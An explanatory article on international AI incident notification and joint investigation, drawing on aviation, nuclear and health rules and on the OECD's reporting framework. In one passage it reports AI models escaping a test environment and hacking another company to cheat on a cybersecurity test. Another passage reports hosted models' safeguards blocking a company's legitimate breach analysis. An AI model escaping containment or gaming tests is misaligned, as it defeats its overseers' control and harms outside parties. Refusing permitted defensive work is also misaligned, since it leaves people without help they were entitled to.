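# International AI incident reporting and joint investigation agreed in advance

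## Why states would agree on fact-finding before an AI incident

International AI incident reporting is the exchange of information between governments about harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. In a joint investigation, the governments concerned also examine the evidence together under agreed rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for example to a person's health or a country's power grid. Aviation, nuclear safety and public health have had international rules for such exchanges for decades, but AI has few, and most are recent. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed only in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

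The arrangements differ a good deal, but the worry behind them is the same. An AI system could cause serious harm across a border, and one government could blame another before anyone has looked at the evidence of what went wrong.

### Accusations arrive before facts

The problem is much older than AI. On 15 February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, killing 266 people. Two days later the *New York Journal* told its readers that an enemy's "infernal machine" had split the ship in two, according to *Destruction of the Maine (1898)*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress (Fisher 2009). The US Navy's board of inquiry took 34 days to conclude that a mine under the hull had set off the ship's ammunition, and it could not determine who had laid the mine. Many newspapers and members of Congress assumed it was Spain, and by late April the two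 countries were at war.

Spain's own inquiry found that no external explosion had destroyed the USS Maine. The Americans hampered that inquiry by refusing to let its investigators examine the ship, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine*. The cause is still in dispute. A second American board blamed a mine in 1911, and a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover blamed a coal fire inside the ship in 1976. Results from a 1998 computer model pointed somewhat towards a mine, though some analysts at the firm that built it disagreed.

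The explosion was not the only cause of the war, since President William McKinley was already under strong pressure to intervene in Cuba. But the case shows that an accusation can come long before an official finding. The accusation came within two days, the finding took five weeks, and the cause has never been settled. McKinley waited for the board, and many Americans thought him weak for it, according to History News Network's *Was Spain to Blame for Blowing Up the "Maine"?*. A leader who has already accused a rival in public is in a worse position, because retracting the accusation means admitting a mistake at home and giving the rival a victory abroad.

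Six years later, a similar incident ended differently. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired for ten to twelve minutes on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, having mistaken them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died. France suggested an international commission of inquiry, a procedure already set out in the 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*. Britain and Russia agreed, and admirals from five navies, including their own, reported in February 1905. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, the majority found that there had been no torpedo boats and that the firing was unjustified, and Russia accepted the report and paid about $300,000. Russia did so even though its own commissioner dissented. The commissioners' text, which Choate (1905) forwarded to Washington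 in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, records his insistence that suspicious vessels had provoked the fire.

Two cases cannot prove that the procedure made the difference. Russia was already at war with Japan and presumably did not want a second enemy. Still, the commission gave both governments an alternative to threatening each other. It also gave Russia a finding it could accept, because the admirals added that nothing in their report discredited the Russian admiral's military qualities or humanity.

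Much of what a government does after a disaster depends on whom it holds responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. The 50 players, some of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent outside anyone's control was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks.

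A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, and in the exercise a week passed before players learned that AI agents were responsible. Players did find steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure, so not knowing the culprit mainly blocks decisions that involve the other state. The designers of these two-hour games hid the culprit on purpose, so the games are evidence of how much can depend on attribution, but not of how often it will.

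### Why AI makes the facts harder to establish

An accident is harm that nobody intended. Misuse is harm caused by someone who deliberately uses an AI system for a purpose its developer forbids, such as when a criminal uses a coding model to break into a bank. An attack is a hostile operation that a state carries out or orders. To the victim, all three can look like an intruder working fast inside the network.

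In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. No human directed the intrusion, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The intrusion was an accident, but it looked like a crime from the outside. An incident can also be both misuse and an attack. In 2025 hackers used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for espionage against tens of organisations. Press reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, describe the hackers as sponsored by the Chinese state. To Anthropic this was misuse, but to the targets it was an attack that used an American product.

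The evidence that would tell these apart is mostly in private hands. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes in its advice on governing AI after a crisis that companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) put senior German, Dutch and French officials through a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited a fictional AI model funded by the officials' own government. The officials had no trustworthy way to judge the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account, which might be biased. Rickover's team saw a similar problem in the navy's investigation of the *Maine*, where they thought the board had a natural tendency to look for causes that did not reflect on the navy.

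A single company also usually doesn't have all the information about an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident are scattered among cloud providers, partner firms and the developers of applications built on a model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) add in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may see its model give dangerous help but never see the resulting harm, because it happens outside the developer's systems. The victim sees the harm but not the model's role in it.

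Even the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how others use it on their own machines. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it themselves. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that such models allow unmonitored access and changes with little oversight. A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its user's nationality. When the American company Hugging Face investigated a breach of its own systems in 2026, it first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported. An outsider who found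 traces of GLM 5.2 on that network could easily have concluded, wrongly, that its user was Chinese.

### Five functions that proposals often run together

Proposals for "AI incident reporting" can mean any of five activities. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude, not legal deadlines.

| Function | Who tells whom | How fast | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Researchers or international bodies tell the public | Continuously, but often well after the event | News reports and other public sources |
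| Reporting | A company or other party tells an authority | Hours to days, with details later | Its own account of the event, the system and the likely cause |
| Notification | One government tells another | Hours | What has happened and where; the cause may be unknown |
| Joint investigation | The states concerned open their evidence to each other | Weeks to months | Activity logs, copies of the model, server records, testimony |
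| Attribution | A government, group of governments or tribunal names who was responsible | Ideally after an investigation, in practice often before | Proof that links the event to a system, a user and whoever gave the order |

Usage varies. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, also use "monitoring" to describe a company watching its own systems, which produces the information that everything else in the table depends on.

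Confusing the functions delays warnings by requiring them to include a cause. The European Commission's reporting template avoids this for companies. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies only have to describe what went wrong and the likely cause in their first report, and can leave the root cause for the final one. Governments need the same leeway when they notify each other. Gomez and colleagues propose escalation criteria, or rules for deciding which incidents are serious enough to pass to other states. Their first test is whether AI was a causal factor at all. Nobody may know that in the early hours, so it matters that the test allows an answer with a stated level of confidence.

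Joint investigation is easily confused with joint attribution. Chatham House recommends "joint attribution" and cites the December 2024 decision by the United Kingdom and the European Union to jointly blame Russia for a cyber threat. In that case, allies made a statement about a third party. A joint investigation like the Dogger Bank inquiry includes the accused state on the panel, which is harder to arrange but much more likely to produce a result that the accused accepts.

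*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution of an AI-run cyber operation into three findings: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. Even the first requires forensic evidence, such as fingerprints in the code or the origin of the servers, that a system under the state's effective control carried out the operation. Showing that the model came from a company in that state is not enough.

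### An invented case

In an invented scenario, one morning payment systems in several countries start rejecting valid transfers and repeating others. Engineers at two banks find that an autonomous agent (an AI program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one) is operating inside the software that settles accounts. Some of its instructions came from an American company's model running on the company's own servers, and others came from a Chinese open-weight model that someone had altered and was running on rented machines in a third country. By noon, commentators in Washington are talking about a Chinese attack and commentators in Beijing about an American one, and both can point to real evidence that the other country's model was involved.

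In the first hour, the spread of the incident matters more than its cause. Responders need to know whether the agent is still running, which payment systems it has reached, which it will reach next, and who can cut it off. They also need to know whether the American company is aware that its model is involved, and which governments need a warning now, even one with few details.

Over the first three days, a government needs to find out which model did what, who held the account with the American company, who rented the machines, and what the unknown user had changed in the Chinese model. It also needs to know whether anyone has told the company and the server owner to keep their logs as evidence. It wants a provisional view on whether it faces an accident, misuse or an attack, because its choice between asking the other government for help and preparing to retaliate depends on the answer.

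Investigators use the first three months to produce the full account, which covers what goal someone gave the agent, whether the damage was part of that goal or a by-product, which safeguards failed, and whether any state knew. They can responsibly address command, the last of the three findings, only after that. They may well find a mundane cause, such as a small firm in the third country that built the agent to move money faster and gave it more access than it needed.

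Investigators have to trace an AI incident back through every organisation involved: the makers of the models, the owner of the hardware, the firm that combined the parts, and anyone who modified them later. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what this would require across borders, including common incident categories, event records that different parties can read, and reliable ways to identify a model. States would need compatible evidence and procedures, but not identical laws.

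### Why the rules have to come first

If Washington and Beijing tried to write those procedures on the second day of the payment crisis, each government would judge every clause by whom it would hurt right then. A rule that companies must hand over their logs would expose the American firm, and a rule that developers must help trace altered copies of their models would burden the Chinese one. A year earlier, neither government could have known which clause would hurt whom, and both could have asked what they would want if they were the victim or were wrongly accused.

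Agreeing in advance would also save states time. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, officials found that they needed international cooperation and that negotiating it during the crisis was too slow. Chatham House therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which governments draft in calm periods and keep ready. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a class of climate-warming refrigerants. A full American-led draft existed years before adoption was politically possible.

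Evidence also depends on decisions made before an incident, since no agreement can recover a log that a company never kept. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of current AI agents may not record enough for an investigator to reconstruct what happened, and that keeping more user data raises privacy problems. Governments and companies therefore have to settle that trade-off before an incident.

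Deciding how much to settle in advance is harder. The 1899 convention, whose preamble names both the Emperor of China and the President of the United States, settled little. It recommended inquiries only for disputes that touched neither "honour nor vital interests", required states to supply only as much evidence as they thought possible, and left the scope of each inquiry to a special agreement. Britain and Russia took 34 days after the shooting to sign theirs, as long as the US Navy had needed for its whole inquiry into the *Maine*, and an AI agent could do a great deal in that time.

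Uncertainty about the next incident makes agreement easier only up to a point, because both sides can still estimate the odds and will bargain accordingly. A country whose companies keep their models on their own servers can guess that a duty to share logs will fall mostly on itself. Signing an agreement also doesn't guarantee compliance, and Chatham House concedes that the use of any prepared text still depends on political will at the time. But a precise text can make a refusal visible. In an 1898 message to Congress, reprinted by History News Network, McKinley said the Spanish authorities had had "the fullest opportunity" to investigate the *Maine*. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Americans had refused to let Spain's investigators examine the ship, but Spain had no agreement to cite in reply.

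## Rules made before AI for air accidents, nuclear accidents and epidemics

If the *Maine* had been an airliner under today's aviation rules, Spain would have led the inquiry because the explosion happened in its territory. The United States would have had the right to send a representative to examine the wreck and argue about the cause. Both governments would have known this before the ship left port. These rules are in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which many proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow from. Other proposals borrow from the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents or the International Health Regulations. Since the aviation and health rules were made, each has covered a case in which the state that held the evidence was also under suspicion.

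### Air accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted Annex 13 in 1951. The French air accident bureau, BEA (2024), reprints the 2020 edition among the legal texts that govern its work. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, summarises the current edition of July 2024.

Annex 13 is the standard model of a no-blame investigation, an inquiry whose only purpose is to prevent recurrence. Courts may still decide who was at fault, but in separate proceedings. The investigating authority must be independent of the state's aviation regulator, since the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the accident.

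Suppose an airliner designed in France, assembled in Germany, registered in Ireland and leased to an Indian airline crashes in Kenya. Annex 13 has already assigned every country involved a role in the investigation.

| State | Role | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Where the accident happened (Kenya) | Leads, or hands the investigation to another state or a regional body | Everything; it controls the wreckage and the recorders |
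| Of registration, operator, design and manufacture (Ireland, India, France, Germany) | Each may send an accredited representative, with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer | All relevant evidence, the reading of the recorders, and the discussions about causes |
| One that supplies information, facilities or experts on request | May send an accredited representative | Possibly only the matters it helped with |
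| One whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | May send an expert | The site, the facts that the lead state releases, and the final report |

Kenya must notify the other four states by the quickest means available. Its message identifies the aircraft and gives the place, the number of dead and the extent of the damage, and Kenya must send it without waiting for missing details. The message does not have to include the cause. If the aircraft had come down on the high seas, or if nobody could establish whose territory it was in, Ireland would lead the investigation as the state of registration.

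The flight recorders, or "black boxes", store cockpit sound and flight data. Kenya's investigator-in-charge has unrestricted control over them and must have them read without delay, if necessary in another country's laboratory. The accredited representatives may take part in the reading, so India does not have to rely on Kenya's transcript. If a Kenyan court also wants the recorders, a court official can travel with them to the laboratory and keep legal custody. In return for this access, the representatives must share all the relevant information they have and may not disclose findings without Kenya's consent.

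Kenya sends a preliminary report within 30 days. It can keep this report confidential, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, though the current edition of Annex 13 recommends publishing one when an accident draws heightened public attention. Kenya later circulates a draft of the final report. The other states have 30 days to comment and can have this extended to 60, whereas the 2020 edition gave them 60 days from the start. If Kenya rejects a comment, it appends the comment to the report, so the public can read a dissent like that of the Russian commissioner on the Dogger Bank inquiry. Kenya should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If the report is late, Kenya must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. It must also reopen a closed investigation if significant new evidence emerges.

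The rules are weakest when the lead state does nothing. ICAO does not normally take part in investigations, so it will not step in unasked. The other states may ask Kenya to hand over the investigation, and if Kenya does not reply within 30 days, the state that asked should go ahead with whatever information it has. But according to a note in the 2020 text that BEA reprints, this does not necessarily give that state access to the site, the wreckage or any other evidence in Kenya.

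Annex 13 mostly concerns events serious enough to investigate. For lesser failures and near misses, the United States has a separate channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using it. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of a piece of restricted airspace, and Accascina entered it, believing that the controller had given clearance. No harm resulted, but the same misunderstanding could kill people on a busier day.

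Accascina's report went to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, rather than to the regulator or an airline. NASA protects the pilot's identity, but any pilot can read the lessons in an open database and a bulletin. A pilot who files promptly gets limited immunity for an unintended violation. In a comment under the article, Justin Philip Flores argued that pilots file because of this immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer the same to AI companies. Flores also pointed out that controllers can see a stray aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing. The system also works inside one country, where a single regulator can promise not to punish, but no authority can make that promise to a government that fears blame from another government.

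### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear rules are much narrower, and states wrote them quickly. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Exactly five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the first day, so it entered into force on 27 October.

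The duty to notify applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites, shipments of nuclear fuel and radioactive power sources in space. The state responsible must "forthwith" report the type, time and location of the accident to the IAEA and to the countries the release may affect.

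The state then sends details as it learns them: the make-up of the release, the weather that will carry it, the protective measures under way, and the "assumed or established cause". Because the cause may be "assumed", a government can report its best guess without committing itself to it. Every member must also name a contact point that answers at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list so that governments don't spend the first hours of a crisis finding out whom to call.

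The convention sets no deadline in hours and provides for no investigation or inspectors. The state where the accident happened judges whether the release could matter to anyone else, and it may supply information in confidence. States can opt out of binding dispute settlement. These limited obligations make the convention easy to sign, and China signed it on the opening day, with a reservation.

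The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents can work despite being weak because radiation is easy to detect. A government that hides a large release has to expect its neighbours' instruments to find it within days, as Sweden's did after Chernobyl. An AI agent spreading through rented servers in several countries sets off no comparable alarm, so under a copy of the convention for AI, governments would have the same duty to notify but could hide an incident with less risk of being caught.

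### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations bind states without each one having to ratify them. When members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopt a change, it takes effect for every state that does not object by a deadline. Members rewrote the regulations into their present form in 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, and amended them again in 2024. The 2024 amendments took effect more slowly than the nuclear convention. One group of states had 24 months' notice, so the changes applied to them only from 19 September 2026 (WHO, 2024).

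National authorities have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event, according to *IHR Brief 2*. Under the amended text published by the Council of the European Union, if the event may be an international emergency, the state must notify WHO through a designated national office within 24 hours of that assessment. This duty applies whatever the event's origin, so a government does not have to know, or admit, whether an outbreak came from nature, an accident or an attack before it notifies WHO.

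To decide what counts, officials use a flow chart in an annex, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. Even one case of smallpox, of polio from the wild virus, of human influenza of a new subtype or of SARS goes straight to WHO. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
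- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions. The questions leave a good deal of room for interpretation, whereas the list of diseases leaves almost none, and the government answering them has the most to lose. Under the last question, a likely trade ban is a reason to notify, but it is also a government's strongest reason to keep quiet.

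### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983, local time, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean Boeing 747 near Sakhalin Island and killed all 269 people on board. The aircraft had strayed hundreds of kilometres off its route from Anchorage to Seoul and crossed Soviet territory.

The accusations came as quickly as those over the *Maine*. Martynov's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a review of Soviet archives by a Russian foreign ministry adviser, records that a senior American official told the Soviet embassy the same morning that a Soviet aircraft had deliberately attacked the airliner. Secretary of State George Shultz repeated this to journalists half an hour later. Moscow at first reported only that an unidentified intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September it admitted that a fighter had stopped the flight, which it called an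 American spying operation.

On 12 September the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have asked the UN secretary-general for an investigation within 14 days. Four days later ICAO's governing council, where no state has a veto, ordered its own inquiry. According to *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, the Soviet government told its delegates to "categorically reject" any investigation by ICAO. The Soviet Union had a legal argument, because the Chicago Convention gives the lead to the state where an accident happens. The United States answered that the wreckage lay in international waters, and that South Korea, where the aircraft was registered, had authorised only the United States and Japan to search for it there.

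Both governments argued from a shared set of rules, which Spain and the United States did not have in 1898. But the roles under those rules depended on whether the aircraft was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit it, and ICAO still could not determine that ten years later.

Moscow cooperated a little. It handed some debris to American and Japanese officials in September, though it refused to have a South Korean present, and in November it showed ICAO's secretary general its preliminary findings. But it withheld the most important evidence, the two flight recorders, which Soviet divers had recovered within about two months of the crash, according to ICAO's later *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*. ICAO finished its first report in December 1983 without them and could only list hypotheses. Washington and Seoul kept asking, and Moscow usually answered that it had nothing more to give,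 according to Martynov's review.

Russia released the flight recorders only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. In October 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, gave a set of secret documents to Korean officials and American relatives of the victims and regretted "that our country did not tell the truth", according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U.S.* The set included a transcript but not the recorders. The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data* reported that Korean officials complained about this. Their complaint was reasonable, because a transcript proves little when it comes from the party under suspicion. In December ICAO's council voted to complete the inquiry, and Russia handed over the original tapes in January 1993.

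The second inquiry took less than six months. According to ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993), the BEA and a French flight-test centre read the recorders, and a Canadian laboratory read tapes from Tokyo air traffic control and the Soviet command centres. The team visited the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia, and the Americans supplied an intelligence transcript of the Soviet pilots' radio traffic. The investigators could not meet the fighter pilot and had to use newspaper interviews (ICAO, 1993). In May they went through their findings with all four governments, and South Korea was given a flight simulation it had requested.

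Because the evidence came from several countries, the team could check each record against the others. ICAO found no sign that anyone had tampered with the tapes. The tapes showed that the autopilot had held one compass heading from soon after Anchorage. The crew had either left it in the wrong mode or switched to the right mode when the plane was too far from the planned route for the autopilot to lock on, and they never noticed. This was the first hypothesis on the 1983 list.

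Both governments' original accounts were partly wrong. The flight was not a spying mission, but the Soviet command had assumed the plane was an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, one of which had been flying near the airliner's path earlier that night. ICAO also found that the Soviet side had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the plane, even though some doubt apparently remained, and had never tried to reach the crew by radio.

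ICAO could work on interception rules without the recorders. It published a manual on intercepting civil aircraft in 1984, and new rules on interception applied from November 1986, as ICAO noted in the later report. States could agree on how a fighter should treat an airliner while they were still accusing each other of lying about why this one had been off course.

### The origins of COVID-19

The Health Regulations require a government to notify WHO of an outbreak, but they give WHO no right to enter the country and look for the source. The search for the origin of COVID-19 therefore depended on negotiation. In 2020 WHO's members asked it to study the question. A team of 17 international and 17 Chinese experts worked in China in January and February 2021, more than a year after the first known cases in Wuhan.

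The joint report by the international and Chinese teams, in March 2021, judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded unusually coolly, saying that the international experts had had difficulty getting raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. In July China rejected a plan for a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The two teams were the same size, but the Chinese side controlled the patient records and decided how much the visitors saw. The visitors had no right comparable to the one Annex 13 gives foreign representatives to be in the room when a flight recorder is read.

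Tedros then set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), with 27 members from many countries. They met 52 times and published their report on 27 June 2025. According to WHO (2025), they concluded that the weight of the evidence suggests the virus passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. They also found that much of the information they needed was missing. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but China had shared none of this with WHO or the panel.

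Governments other than China also withheld information. Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive* reported that the panel lacked access to key American and German intelligence reports. What China withheld matters more, because the patients, markets and laboratories are all there. But a government also makes the investigators' work harder if it publicly suspects a leak and will not show them its reasons.

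The panel found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately manipulated the virus in a laboratory from which it then escaped, according to The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025). This does not rule out the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and Tedros said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration. One critic, Viscount Ridley, told the news agency IPS that the report added "almost nothing" to what independent investigators had found years earlier. This is harsh, but the panel had no new data and could not have added much.

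In February 2026, 23 of the 27 members restated in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source, but that when, where and how the pandemic began can't be known for certain without the missing data. Their term had ended in October 2025, and WHO was recruiting members for a second term. The political dispute has continued. In July 2026 the White House accused Anthony Fauci, a former chief medical adviser to the US president, of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate, accuses Fauci of pushing "preferred narrative"* (2026).

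### What held when governments were hostile

Two cases provide little evidence for how to design rules for AI, and they differ in more than their rules. The cause of an outbreak is much harder to trace than the cause of an air accident. But some of the differences between the cases seem to come from what states had agreed beforehand.

When the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, nobody disputed that there should be an investigation. The Soviet Union claimed the right to lead it, and ICAO began its own inquiry within weeks. No rule required an inquiry into the origin of COVID-19, so WHO members first had to ask for one, and WHO then had to agree the terms with China. An automatic trigger also makes it easier for a government to call for an inquiry, because the request is much less of an accusation when every crash leads to one.

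Fixed roles were less effective in practice than on paper. They gave Moscow a respectable argument for keeping ICAO out, and they could not settle who was in charge while the location was in dispute. This problem would be worse in an AI incident. In the invented payment crisis, which spanned several countries, a rule that the state of occurrence leads the investigation would start an argument about where the incident occurred.

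The physical evidence held up best. The recorders had stored their data automatically, before anyone had a reason to lie, and the tapes could still settle the main question after the Soviet and then Russian governments had held them for nine years. The tapes were convincing because other governments had records to compare them with. The Wuhan investigation had no equivalent evidence. China could still release the patient sequences, but the animals from the markets are long gone. A developer's logs can be as informative as a flight recorder, but they are far easier to delete or edit. If the developer has the only copy, outsiders can't check the evidence independently, just as ICAO couldn't examine the recorders in 1983.

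Access failed in both cases because none of the three sets of rules lets foreign investigators collect evidence on a state's territory without its consent. Few governments would have signed rules that did. The flight recorders left Moscow because a new government was willing to embarrass the old one, not because of any clause in Annex 13, and no agreement can guarantee that willingness. States can, however, decide in advance where evidence will be kept, for instance by storing a copy of critical records outside the country that might later want to hide them.

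## The OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, 2023 to 2026

Volunteers built the first public records of AI incidents, mostly from newspaper stories. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which records harms and near harms involving AI systems. A second collection, AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), has a looser scope. Anyone can submit an entry to either one, and a reviewer checks each entry before publication.

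In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, two Indian government researchers, Agarwal and Nene (2025), submitted an incident to each of two databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and found that they had only six data fields in common. The AI Incident Database had no field for the country where an incident occurred, and AIAAIC had no comparable field for the victims. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents. Four named contributors had supplied about half of them, and the most common source was the Guardian. Almost 47% of AIAAIC's 905 entries concerned the United States alone, and about 6% concerned China. This probably reflects what the contributors read more than where AI systems fail.

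The AI Incident Database added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures from the annual AI Index that the security firm RockCyber reported. By September 2026, the numbering on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697.

### Definitions that leave out blame

In January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group to define AI incidents and design a common way to report them. The group was also to test the definitions on real events by tracking the news.

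The group began with vocabulary. OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, from October 2023, compared how AI policy and older safety fields use terms such as incident, hazard and near miss. The aim, as the OECD put it, was a definition both "precise" and "adaptable". The result came in May 2024 with OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). It lists the harms that make an event an AI incident, whether the AI system leads to them directly or indirectly:

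- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Serious incidents and disasters rank above ordinary incidents. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

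These definitions do not depend on intent. In the hypothetical case of the failing payment systems, the disruption would count as an incident whether an accident, misuse or an attack caused it. The International Health Regulations treat outbreaks the same way. For governments that distrust each other, the omission of intent is the most useful feature of the OECD's wording. They can agree that an incident has happened while disagreeing about who caused it, though they must still agree that an AI system was involved.

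The definition's list of harms includes breaches of intellectual property law, so a copyright dispute counts as an AI incident just as a power cut does. Governments that wanted to alert each other only to emergencies would therefore need to use the higher levels or a separate test.

### Twenty-nine criteria, seven of them mandatory

A definition helps people decide whether to report an event, and the framework that the OECD published in February 2025 is meant to set out what they should record about it. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

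Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

| Mandatory criterion | What the reporter has to supply |
|---|---|
| Title | A name for the incident |
| Description | An account in the reporter's own words |
| Link to the AI system | One or more options: the system caused the harm directly, contributed to it or failed to act; people misused it, relied on it too much, made a mistake or broke legal rules; or "other" |
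| Submitter | Role, email, affiliation and relation to the incident, for instance as a regulator, a user or an employee of the developer |
| Supporting material | Links or uploaded documents |
| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or other |
| Type of harm | Physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, to public interest or critical infrastructure, to human rights, or other |

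A valid report can therefore leave out the date, the country, the name of the AI system, the company that made it, the number of deaths, the critical services affected and the steps for reproducing the incident. This makes sense for a pensioner who has lost money to a deepfake and doesn't know whose software produced it, but a report without these details would make a poor warning from one government to another. Perset and colleagues expected authorities to adapt the list, and suggest that other reporting systems could make more of the criteria mandatory. For a warning between governments, the time, the place and the critical services affected would be obvious candidates.

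The third criterion requires the reporter to choose how the AI system relates to the incident, but the list has no option for "not yet known". A careful official could write that under "other". The nuclear convention handles this problem better by allowing an assumed cause.

None of the 29 criteria requires anyone to keep evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies what would help an investigator work out why an AI agent caused harm: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. A reporter could attach logs as supporting material if the developer still had them and chose to hand them over. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need further guidelines to get information about causes from those with privileged access. The framework is not binding and is meant to complement national rules. The OECD has encouraged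 national authorities to test it.

### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incidents Monitor, now the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, first went online in 2023. The launch announcement by the OECD described a scan of 150,000 news sources. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the same number as articles per day, which is rather less impressive. Since November 2024 the process has worked as follows:

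1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". It passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
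4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the severity and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, with preference for outlets that rank highly in their own countries.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the event belongs with one of them or needs a new entry.

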